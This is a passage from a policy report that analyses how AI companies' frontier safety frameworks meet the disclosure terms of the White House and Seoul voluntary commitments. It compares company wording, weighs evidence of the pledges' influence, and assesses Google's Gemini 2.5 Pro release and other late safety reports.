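The content of Amazon's promise is much weaker. "Information about" an evaluation could mean a full set of results or a sentence confirming that Amazon had tested the model. Wang and colleagues had found no published results from Amazon's adversarial testing by the end of 2024, and this term does not clearly commit the company to publishing them. It also omits limitations, intended uses and bias, all of which the White House pledge covers.

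Amazon has published more than this wording requires. Its technical report on the Nova Premier model is dated 30 April 2025 (Amazon, 2025), and Amazon also released a separate evaluation of the model under the framework. The evaluation covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and included uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Amazon has since published a similar evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite.

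### Current practice at Cohere and Meta

Cohere writes in the present tense that it publishes documentation on its models' capabilities, evaluation results and limitations, including model cards and a usage policy. This matches much of the White House pledge. Cohere also publishes the results of tests such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text. Most other frameworks leave bias to separate policies, so Cohere's is unusually close to the pledge on societal risks.

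A description of current practice is weaker than a promise, though. If Cohere stopped publishing model cards next year, its statement about 2025 would still be accurate. Readers also learn little about severe risks from published evaluation results if the company mostly tests for other things.

Cohere gives a fairly full account of how outsiders are involved, as paragraph VIII calls for. Before major releases, independent testers try to break into the software packages that contain its models, and red-teaming may include outside organisations such as the US standards agency NIST. Cohere also thanks researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both civil society groups, for reviewing the framework. It doesn't promise to name the outsiders who tested a particular model.

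In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) says it plans "to continue sharing relevant information" about how it develops and evaluates models, through model cards and research papers. The words "plan" and "relevant" leave Meta room to publish less. For instance, a model card with no adversarial test results would be hard to call a breach of this term.

Meta's main argument about transparency is that it releases many of its models openly, so anyone can download and study them. Outsiders can then check some of Meta's claims, which a model card alone does not allow. But they still cannot see what Meta found before release, how long it tested, or why it judged the risk acceptable. The argument also depends on Meta continuing to release its models, and the framework rules out releasing those it rates as high risk, so outsiders would have no copy to examine.

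Meta's framework describes threat scenarios, which are accounts of how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe. Meta discloses that it has left out some of the steps and capabilities involved while it works out how to balance transparency and security. Neither pledge requires a company to disclose such omissions or explain them.

Meta follows the Seoul text more closely on scope, using nearly the same definition of a frontier model. It can therefore also decide that a model less capable than its rivals is outside the framework.

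### Possible disclosures at xAI

xAI's draft has the longest list of possible disclosures and one of the weakest commitments to them. The company "may publish" reviews of its own compliance, benchmark results, and figures on its internal use of AI, such as the percentage of its code that its Grok models write. It may also publish surveys of employees' expectations about future capabilities. Several of these go well beyond the baseline. The figures on code, for example, could help outsiders judge how far AI is speeding up the development of more AI.

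xAI says only that it "may publish" information, so it could publish nothing without breaking its commitment. It also reserves the right to redact information to protect public safety, national security or its intellectual property, without any balancing test. It may, but need not, give complete versions to government agencies or qualified external red teams, an option that resembles the Seoul provision on trusted actors.

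In the draft's firmest disclosure term, xAI promises to publish material changes to its benchmarks or thresholds within a reasonable period. xAI also planned to release an updated framework within three months, but the next full version (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, six months after the draft. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out the delay and said that xAI had never implemented the draft. The post harshly criticized the new version overall but considered its transparency section better than nothing, particularly the plan to assess internal use of AI.

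In July 2025, between the two versions, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. The draft gives little basis for calling this a breach, because it made publication optional and might not have covered a model already in development. The Seoul commitments give a stronger basis, since xAI had affirmed the practice of publicly reporting capabilities and limitations. But they set no deadline for such reports, so a missing report on release day is evidence of poor transparency but does not prove that xAI broke its commitment.

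### Annual reports at G42 and approvals at Nvidia

G42 promises "annual transparency reports" in the summary of its *Frontier AI Safety Framework*. When it published the framework, G42 (2025) also announced independent audits and a governance board to oversee compliance. The company has since issued a *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

Yearly reporting fits paragraph VII well, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to use a new model. If G42 released a model in February and reported in December, customers could use it for ten months before reading how the company had applied its framework.

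Nvidia assigns each model a risk score, and models with higher scores get more scrutiny. At the highest level, MR5, an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, has to approve a detailed risk assessment. At MR4, the leader of the business unit has to approve it. An outsider could not check whether Nvidia follows these internal rules unless it published the scores or the assessments.

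In March 2025, METR found accountability measures, which include internal oversight, in ten of the 12 frameworks, all except Nvidia's and xAI's. By December it found them in all 12. xAI had rewritten its framework by then, but METR's index records no update to Nvidia's, so METR probably changed its reading of that document.

Amazon and Microsoft both tell their executives more than they promise to tell the public. If an Amazon model crosses a critical threshold, the testing team reports it to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's leaders then review the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Microsoft's executives receive a written case that the risks are low enough and that any remaining risk is worth accepting. Neither company promises to publish these documents, though they would be some of the best evidence of how each company carries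 out its framework.

The table compares the main public terms. It leaves out Nvidia, whose terms above concern internal approval.

| Company | What the public should receive | How firm the wording is | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Capabilities, limitations, relevant evaluations and risk classification | "Will be shared publicly" | No date |
| Amazon | Information about safety and security evaluations | "Will publish" | At launch |
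| Cohere | Capabilities, evaluation results, limitations and model cards | Describes current practice | No date |
| Meta | Relevant information on development and evaluation | "Plan to continue sharing" | No date |
| xAI | Compliance reviews, benchmark results, internal AI use and employee surveys | "May publish" | Benchmark results on major releases |
| G42 | Transparency reports | Promised in its summary | Every year |

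### SaferAI's rating of the frameworks

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored all 12 frameworks on METR's list against 65 weighted criteria. They published each of the 780 scores with the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can check the evidence.

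The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment, and governance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all these best practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes transparency and audits, with a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying terms their rivals had already accepted, without waiting for new scientific methods.

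Outside scrutiny is difficult when nobody inside a company is clearly responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each, and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors. Without an internal auditor, a company may have no independent record of compliance to publish.

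SaferAI also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. Some had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a change log and reasons. SaferAI concluded that the frameworks worked better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding them to account.

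The overall percentages cover much more than transparency, which is one of six topics within governance, one of four groups. If every group and topic counted equally, transparency would make up about 4% of the total, and transparency and audits together about 8%. The actual weights may differ, but a company could improve its disclosure terms a great deal and barely change its overall score. The individual criteria are therefore more useful for assessing disclosure.

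Cohere's scores depended heavily on what was being measured. It came last in SaferAI's rating, with 8%, but scored 71% for public reporting in the study by Wang and colleagues. SaferAI looked for a system to manage catastrophic risks, which Cohere had largely declined to write. Cohere did much better in the other study because it had published plenty of the information about its model that Wang and colleagues were checking for.

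G42, one of the companies SaferAI rates, says it developed its framework with SaferAI and METR, so SaferAI later scored a document it had helped with. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the proposal that supplied its criteria. Neither fact shows that the scores are wrong, and the published reasoning makes bias easier to detect. But a reader who rejects the comparison with nuclear power has less reason to accept the low marks.

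### Wording and conduct

These ratings judge companies' written commitments, which SaferAI acknowledges may not reflect actual practice. Amazon's framework promises only "information" about evaluations, but the company has published separate evaluations of two models. xAI's draft has a section on public transparency, but according to the AI Lab Watch post, the company never put it into practice. A rating based only on the text could be too harsh on Amazon and too generous to xAI.

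The objection is strong if someone uses a framework's score to decide whether a company is safe or open. It is much weaker for judging whether the company kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework with certain contents, because the document is then the main evidence. Wording also determines what outsiders can check later. They can easily check on release day whether Amazon kept its promise to publish at launch, but xAI's list of things it may publish gives them almost nothing to check.

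Ratings of companies' conduct are also limited, because outsiders see only the conduct that companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's ratings are broader than SaferAI's and cover companies' evaluations and other practices as well as their frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI and Mistral received failing overall grades in the institute's July 2026 index. xAI failed even though it had a framework, while Mistral was among the signatories without one in METR's December 2025 list.

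A sensible way to judge disclosure is to read a framework's wording and then look for the documents it promises. Under Microsoft's framework, for example, a reader would look for a risk classification whenever the company releases a model that has gone through its deeper assessment. A missing classification is a specific shortfall that neither a letter grade nor a percentage would reveal.

Wording matters even more where a law can enforce it. SaferAI notes that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to write vague ones. A company that says it may publish test results at launch, rather than promising to, has very little it could violate.

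## How to tell whether a pledge shaped a framework

A company can keep a pledge without changing anything it does. If it already published model cards when it signed, a promise to publish them gives readers no new information, although it makes stopping harder to excuse. To judge how much a pledge shaped a framework, an outsider has to estimate what the company would have written without the pledge, which nobody can observe directly.

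Four kinds of evidence help show whether a pledge shaped a company's framework. The framework may cite the pledge or copy its wording. The timing may fit, for example if the framework appeared just before a deadline. The company's earlier publications also give some idea of what it would have disclosed anyway. Any of these can mislead on its own, and they support different conclusions for companies that had frameworks before Seoul and companies that wrote theirs for the Paris summit.

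### Citation

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic names the White House commitments and links to the official fact sheet on at least five pages. It says it had "previously committed to" many of its measures for current models.

The company's announcement of the policy also suggests that the pledge's influence was limited. Anthropic promised not to deploy more dangerous models if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which is roughly what companies had promised the White House. Anthropic connected its ordinary safeguards to the pledge, but it credited ARC Evals, now METR, with originating the broader framework that "inspired our approach".

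A framework can help a company meet a pledge that did not prompt it. In its beta framework, OpenAI calls its safety work "one more way in which we are meeting" the July 2023 commitments, and OpenAI's Aleksander Madry used the same phrase in a statement to the US Senate. But the same page of the framework praises other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and links to a post by ARC Evals, so the example of those organisations is another possible explanation for the framework.

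The table shows how six companies described the connection in February 2025, either in the framework or in the announcement of it.

| Company | Pledge cited | Stated connection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Seoul | The framework "has its genesis in" the commitments |
| Meta | Seoul | "In line with" the commitments |
| Amazon | Seoul | "Consistent with" Amazon's endorsement of them |
| G42 | Seoul, and the Bletchley Declaration | Publication reinforces G42's commitment to both |
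| Cohere | Seoul, among others | "Part of several industry commitments" |
| xAI | Neither | None |

Only Microsoft says that its framework came from the pledge. Amazon calls its framework "consistent with" the pledge, which could describe a document it would have written anyway. xAI's draft mentions neither pledge but is dated the day the Paris summit opened, so a missing citation is poor evidence that a pledge had no effect.

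Citing a pledge is also easy, and a company gains credit with governments by saying its work fulfils a promise, whatever its real reasons for the work. A citation can stay in a document after circumstances change. Microsoft repeated the sentence about Seoul in the 2026 version of its framework, even though laws in the European Union, California and New York now help determine which models the company screens.

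### Copied wording

Copied wording is stronger evidence that a pledge shaped a framework than a citation is, and the clearest example is Anthropic's passage on protecting model weights. The table compares that passage with commitment 3 of the White House text, and Anthropic's model-card term with commitment 6.

| Subject | White House commitments | Anthropic's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of model weights | "Core intellectual property" | "Core intellectual property" |
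| Main concern | "Cybersecurity and insider threat risks" | "Cybersecurity and insider threat risks" |
| Access to weights | "Those whose job function requires it" | "Those whose job function requires it" |
| Insider threats | "A robust insider threat detection program" | "A robust insider threat detection program" |
| Storage | "An appropriately secure environment" | "An appropriately secure environment" |
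| What to publish | "Reports for all new significant model public releases" | "Model cards for significant new models" |
| Uses | "Domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "Intended use cases" |
| Societal risks | "Fairness and bias" | Not in the model-card term |
| Adversarial testing | Results | Not in the model-card term |

The matches in the first five rows are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic kept the phrase "with regards to", where most editors would write "with regard to", and introduced the passage as "in keeping with our commitments earlier this year". It dropped two limits from the White House text, which covers only unreleased weights and only models in scope. In an appendix, Anthropic calls its security themes a "superset" of the voluntary commitments and adds measures such as visitor logs and regular reviews of suppliers.

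This is strong evidence that the pledge shaped the framework, but it concerns security rather than disclosure. The model-card term is a much looser match. It shares "significant", "capabilities" and "limitations" with commitment 6, but these are common words for describing a model card. A phrase about fairness and bias, or about what is "responsible to publicly disclose", would have been stronger evidence, but Anthropic used neither. Both texts may describe a practice that the leading companies already had.

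Even the security wording has an uncertain origin. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the commitments as the outcome of a process "coordinated by the White House", so the companies may have supplied some of the language. Anthropic could then have been repeating words it had helped write.

The Seoul text also influenced the wording of later frameworks. Meta defines its scope as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", the same words the UK and Republic of Korea governments used. It also writes that its thresholds can, "in the extreme", mean restricting development or release, and the Seoul text introduces the same idea with the same phrase.

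Microsoft's promise to publish information about its models is the closest match to a disclosure term in the pledges, because it gives the same two reasons for caution as paragraph VII, in the same order. These are also the obvious reasons for a technology company to withhold information, so the match suggests that the pledge shaped Microsoft's framework but doesn't prove it.

### Timing

Dates can rule out a pledge's influence on a framework more easily than they can establish it. The 2024 Seoul commitments came too late to have shaped the frameworks of 2023, and the Group of Seven's October 2023 code of conduct came too late to have shaped Anthropic's policy of September 2023.

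It is harder to tell what shaped OpenAI's beta framework because any of four earlier developments could have influenced it. The framework appeared on 18 December 2023, five months after the White House pledge, three months after Anthropic's policy, and about seven weeks after the Bletchley summit and the Group of Seven's code.

The Paris deadline had a clearer effect. Seven companies published their first frameworks around the summit, compared with five in the previous 16 months. The idea had been public since September 2023, so the cluster is hard to explain without the deadline. But the deadline may have affected only when companies published, not whether they did. A company that had already drafted a framework might have waited to release it until ministers and reporters would be paying attention.

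Magic published its policy in 2024 but did not sign the Seoul commitments until February 2025, so a company could have a framework without signing first. Magic could still have been responding to the expectations that other companies created by signing.

### What companies already published

OpenAI released a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House pledge. The card covered red-teaming by outside experts and risks ranging from biased output to weapons. Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in July 2023, shortly before the pledge. The pledge did not require a report on either model, because both came before it.

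GPT-4's system card is better evidence than Claude 2's model card of disclosure that was independent of the pledge. Anthropic probably knew what it was about to promise by the time Claude 2 came out, and it may have prepared the model card with that in mind.

The frameworks also present model reports as an existing practice. Anthropic's term on model cards links to the Claude 2 card as the latest example. OpenAI lists system cards among the safety processes it "already has", and said in its July 2023 announcement that it would "continue to pilot and refine" its governance practices. These two companies would probably have published most of their reports without the pledge.

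A written pledge can matter even if it only restates a company's usual practice, because it gives critics firmer grounds to object if the company departs from that practice. OpenAI departed from its usual practice when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

It is difficult to reconstruct what most other signatories disclosed before they signed. The study by Wang and colleagues does not provide that baseline, because it scored what companies had published by the end of 2024 and has no earlier scores. A company that scored 71% may have improved a great deal since 2023 or not at all.

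Another rough comparison is between companies that signed in Seoul and those that did not. On METR's list, eight of the ten companies that signed both pledges have published a framework, as have four of the ten that signed only in Seoul. None of the six that signed only the White House commitments is on the list. The Seoul pledge may explain this difference, but companies that expected to build frontier models were probably more likely both to sign it and to publish a framework. The six White House-only signatories include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which had less reason to write a policy for such models.

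### Rival influences

The influence of ARC Evals is the most important rival to the pledges as an explanation for the 2023 frameworks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the group helped Anthropic write version 1.0 of its responsible scaling policy and published its own outline of such a policy a few days after Anthropic's came out. It had also tested Claude and GPT-4 before their release. The Federation found that OpenAI's beta framework was structurally similar to the outline, despite its new terminology.

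The group's influence continued after Seoul. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its framework, and METR also advised G42.

METR and the Seoul pledge can both have shaped the same framework. An adviser such as METR can tell a company what to write, and a public deadline gives the company a reason to ask for that advice. Amazon cites the pledge and thanks METR on the same page, and both probably mattered.

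The British government's request for safety policies before the Bletchley summit was another influence. In a response dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) reported progress on the White House commitments and described its work on a Preparedness Framework, which it published less than two months later. The two influences are difficult to separate because OpenAI reported on the American pledge in its response to the British request.

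*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that the UK lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry. Its request could still prompt companies to publish. Microsoft (2023) prepared a response for the summit, and Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) covered model evaluation, risk assessment and documentation. But neither company published a safety framework until February 2025, well over a year later. The British request alone was therefore not enough to get a framework from either company, which strengthens the case that the Seoul deadline mattered to them.

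The Group of Seven's code has similar reporting provisions to the White House pledge, so a company that signed up to both could publish one model card and count it towards each. Microsoft noted "significant overlap in core expectations" across the frameworks it had worked with in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). This overlap makes it nearly impossible to attribute a general promise to report capabilities and limitations to any one framework.

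### Which way the influence ran

The Seoul text asks for much that Anthropic and OpenAI had already put in writing.

| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before and during training, as appropriate | Tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Tests before, during and after training, including after any rise of more than twofold in effective compute |
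| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | AI Safety Levels | Four risk levels in each category |
| Monitor how close a model is to a threshold | Tests that trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer | Forecasts of future risk levels |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay deployment | No deployment above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", after safeguards |
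| Assign roles and responsibilities | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group |
| Be publicly transparent about implementation | Share evaluation results "where possible" | No firm promise |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Partial explanation | Audits, with no promise to publish them |

The first five rows match closely in substance, though not in wording. The Seoul text very likely drew on the two frameworks, since both predate it and the British government acknowledged that some companies had already published theirs. It may also have drawn on ARC Evals' outline or Britain's own 2023 paper. For Anthropic and OpenAI, these parts of the pledge described existing policy. The same is probably true of Google, though less clearly, because it published its framework only days before signing.

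The last two rows differ because they cover disclosure, where the Seoul text went further than either framework and so had the most room to change what the leading companies did. The next major version of Anthropic's policy, published five months after the summit, added public summaries of the company's reports and a yearly outside review of its compliance. These changes fit paragraphs VII and VIII, so the pledge is a plausible cause, though a year of using the policy could have led Anthropic to some of the same changes. OpenAI signed the same text, but its progress report before the Paris summit pointed to the framework it had published in 2023, so any effect the pledge had on disclosure depended heavily on the company.

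Some companies have presented the pledges as a record of past work. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), Amazon said that the Seoul commitments "in many ways represent the culmination of a multi-year effort". The statement is weak evidence about Amazon's practice, because the company had no safety framework at the time and published one nine months later. Signatories also have a reason to suggest that a new promise will require little change.

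The argument that the pledges set a floor, spreading the leading developers' practice to other companies, is strongest for companies that adopted frameworks later. Three leading developers had frameworks before Seoul, and 12 companies had them after Paris. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president quoted by Transformer, said the White House commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and with governments globally. The Seoul text supports her account, since it repeats the White House headings and extends them to companies that had never signed in Washington.

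The pledge set a low and uneven baseline for disclosure, because eight of the 20 signatories are not among the 12 companies METR lists and the disclosure terms of the others vary widely. It had more effect on whether companies published a document than on what the document contained.

The two accounts are compatible, because governments could take a practice from the leading companies and ask others to adopt it. Seven of the nine later adopters first published a framework around the Paris deadline, and at least five of those seven cite the Seoul pledge. The evidence that the pledge shaped a framework is strongest for Microsoft, which also says its framework originated in the commitments. Microsoft therefore offers better support for the argument that voluntary pledges change what companies publish than Anthropic or OpenAI, whose model reports and frameworks mostly predate the pledges.

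## Checking the Gemini 2.5 Pro release against the pledges

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and five months later 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Their strongest charge is that Google did not explain how outsiders helped test the model. The better-known complaint, that the safety report came late, is harder to support because neither pledge sets a deadline for reporting on a model.

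### From the release to the open letter

The dates below come mainly from an August 2025 TIME article and *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the lawmakers' letter.

| Date (2025) | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" |
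| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no model card because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a model card that does not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds dangerous-capability results and mentions unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | The lawmakers' letter appears, and Google replies that it is meeting its commitments |

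Criticism began within days. Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. On 9 April, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google appeared to have breached both the White House and Seoul commitments. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release, but did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it. The British institute had tested earlier Gemini models.

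The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave benchmark scores, five automated safety scores, suitable uses and some general limitations, such as a tendency to make things up. Google listed human red-teaming and tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among its evaluations, but published no results from either. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its testing or had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all users.

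The 28 April update was much more useful. TIME described it as a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the March model had not reached any of the company's thresholds for severe risk. But the model had reached an "alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, an early warning that Google sets well below the severe-risk threshold. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for over a month before any of this information was available.

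Some of the safety scores also changed. In April, Google reported that the model broke its safety policies on image prompts 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, it reported an improvement of 0.8 points for the same model. Google said it had improved its tests and that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

### Did an "experimental" model count as released?

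According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing report by saying that Google makes experimental models available in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes a model card when the production version launches. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

Days before Doshi spoke, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. This defence would be reasonable if Google had instead given the model to a few hundred invited testers. The label also did not mark a difference in the model itself. Google explained in a footnote to the May card that the model it called "Preview" in April was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)".

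The White House pledge covers "public releases" and makes no exception for experimental ones, so the label does not exempt Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was also almost certainly powerful enough to be in scope. Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and the table in the April card broadly supports this, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on a software engineering test and GPT-4.5 on a factual knowledge test. The model also far surpassed the 2023 version of GPT-4, so both readings of the July scope clause would include it.

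The Seoul text is less clear because it refers to "deploying" a model without defining the word. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the lawmakers argue that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. That reading is more sensible because otherwise a company could put off its duties for as long as it labelled a product "experimental".

### The charges against the wording

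| Charge | Relevant text | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Google released the model without a report | White House commitment 6 | In spirit only, since there is no deadline |
| The first model card left out required contents | White House commitment 6 | Yes, for the April card on its own |
| Google published its safety report too late | Seoul paragraph I | In spirit only, since the paragraph concerns assessing risk |
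| Google had not finished assessing the risks before release | Seoul paragraph I | Unproven, and depends partly on whether "experimental" means not deployed |
| The British institute received the model only after release | Seoul paragraph I | No |
| Google gave too little information about its testing | Seoul paragraph VII | In spirit, until 28 April |
| Google did not explain the role of outsiders | Seoul paragraph VIII | Yes, at least until August |

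The lawmakers' letter concerns only the Seoul commitments, but Transformer argued that Google had also broken its 2023 White House pledge, as did Nolan and Kahn. In March and early April, that charge held only if the pledge required a report on the day of release. Many people would read it that way, but its text sets no such deadline, and Google had said a report was coming.

The stronger objection is that the April card lacked two things the pledge calls for, the results of adversarial testing and a discussion of fairness and bias. The May card still gave automated safety scores rather than the results of human red-teaming. It listed hate speech among the content Google tries to prevent but did not discuss bias. A final judgement has to include the June technical report, which could fill these gaps because the pledge allows a company to report in more than one document.

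PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments by publishing late and not mentioning external testing at first. "Spirit" is a fair word, because the UK and Republic of Korea governments ask companies in that paragraph to assess risks before deployment, which a company could do thoroughly without publishing anything.

The model cards do not settle the more serious question of whether Google had finished its assessment by 25 March. In April, Google wrote that it had run evaluations "prior to release", but the card was for the version it called a preview, so "release" could mean the April launch. In May, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, but it did not date its tests of Gemini 2.5. Google could therefore have relied partly on the Gemini 2.0 results when it released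 Gemini 2.5 Pro, and run some of the tests for severe risks afterwards.

If so, Google could argue that a forecast based on an earlier model is a kind of risk assessment, since paragraph I does not prescribe a method. It could instead argue that an experimental release was not a deployment, so it still had time. The first argument is stronger, but the cyber result weakens it, because the new model came closer to a threshold than Google's regular testing schedule was meant to allow without a response.

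Giving the UK AI Security Institute late access did not breach paragraph I. Under that paragraph, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments, and Google's home government is the United States. But the timing does make Google's defence look weaker. A spokesperson told TIME that models undergo checks by the institute and other testers "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception, yet the institute received the model only after the public could use it.

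**Paragraph VII.** The promise to be publicly transparent about implementation also has no deadline, so the gap before 28 April violates at most the spirit of the promise. Google did fairly well after that. By May it had published its thresholds, its results, the warning it had triggered and its response, which is more than many signatories have promised to publish in their frameworks.

Google left out the findings of outside testers, an omission that deserves more attention than it received. It wrote that these testers had helped to evaluate the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it was reporting "solely on internal evaluations". The outsiders' work included chemistry, while Google's own experts did not run open-ended tests for chemical risks, so the chemistry results that readers got were multiple-choice scores. Google might have had good safety reasons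 for withholding the outsiders' findings, but it did not give any.

In paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders, such as governments, take part in assessing risks. In April, Google first said nothing about outside testers, then mentioned them without identifying them. It also declined to tell reporters whether any government was involved. According to PauseAI, the technical reports that followed up to June did not include this information either.

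Google could argue that Paragraph VIII does not explicitly require a company to name its testers, or that it can be read as asking for a general account of the company's practice rather than one for each model. But "third party external testers" barely explains anyone's role, and a reader could not tell from it whether governments took part. Google had also already published the documents where the explanation belonged, so it could not easily say that the explanation was still to come.

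In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This largely met the commitment, but in TIME's account, Google did not say what each group had tested and did not mention the American institute. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) listed the same three companies on its website as testers of its models, including Gemini 3.

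The lawmakers' letter is right about paragraph VIII but unfair in one respect. Its complaint that only a "minimal" model card appeared after a month fits the April 16 card better than the long update that followed. The letter also asks Google to define deployment, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and give exact dates for outside testing. These requests are sensible, but the Seoul text requires none of them, so a company could refuse all three and still keep its commitments.

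### Was Google singled out?

A common reply to the letter is that other companies disclosed less and drew less criticism. There is a good deal of truth in this, since neither xAI nor Meta received a letter from 60 lawmakers. Google published detailed results for severe risks within five weeks, while xAI released Grok 4 in July with no report. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one.

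Chinese developers publish even less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. The nine companies include two Seoul signatories, MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). Most of the others never signed, some of the models predate the pledges, and many were probably not frontier models, so these figures are not a count of broken promises.

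Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too, and had chosen Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so British lawmakers had more reason to write to it than to xAI. xAI also received plenty of criticism, mostly from researchers. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a competitor, called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless".

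The comparison is a good reason not to treat Google as the worst offender, but it is irrelevant to whether Google kept its own promises. It would also be a poor standard for judging other companies, since all but the worst could use it as a defense.

### Other late and missing reports

| Release | Report at launch? | Company's reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (February 2025) | No | Said it had tested rigorously | Report after 22 days |
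| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | No | "Experimental" release | Model card after 22 days, fuller results after 34 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No | "Not a frontier model" | No separate system card planned |
| xAI Grok 4 (July 2025) | No | Did not answer Fortune's questions | Model card later |
| xAI Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | No | No public reason known | Model card later |

OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, went without a safety report for exactly as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. OpenAI gave the publication Transformer some information about its testing when asked, but the pledge calls for a published report.

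GPT-4.1 differs because OpenAI disputed that it owed a report. Kahn and Nolan explain that OpenAI was comparing the model with its reasoning models, such as o3, which outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so it was not yet part of the frontier of released models.

OpenAI could have made a stronger comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public for three weeks when GPT-4.1 was released. In Google's May model card, GPT-4.1 trails the March version of Gemini on all six benchmarks that have scores for both, including 5.4% against 18.8% on a very hard general exam. These scores support OpenAI's defence, provided the scope clause refers to the frontier at the time of release.

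There was still a strong safety argument for publishing a report. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had tested and rated safe enough to release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether the newer model would get the same rating. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May and repeated its defence, but also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often.

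xAI had the weakest case in 2025. It did not respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments, so the charge has to rest on them. At the end of August, TIME still counted the report as missing.

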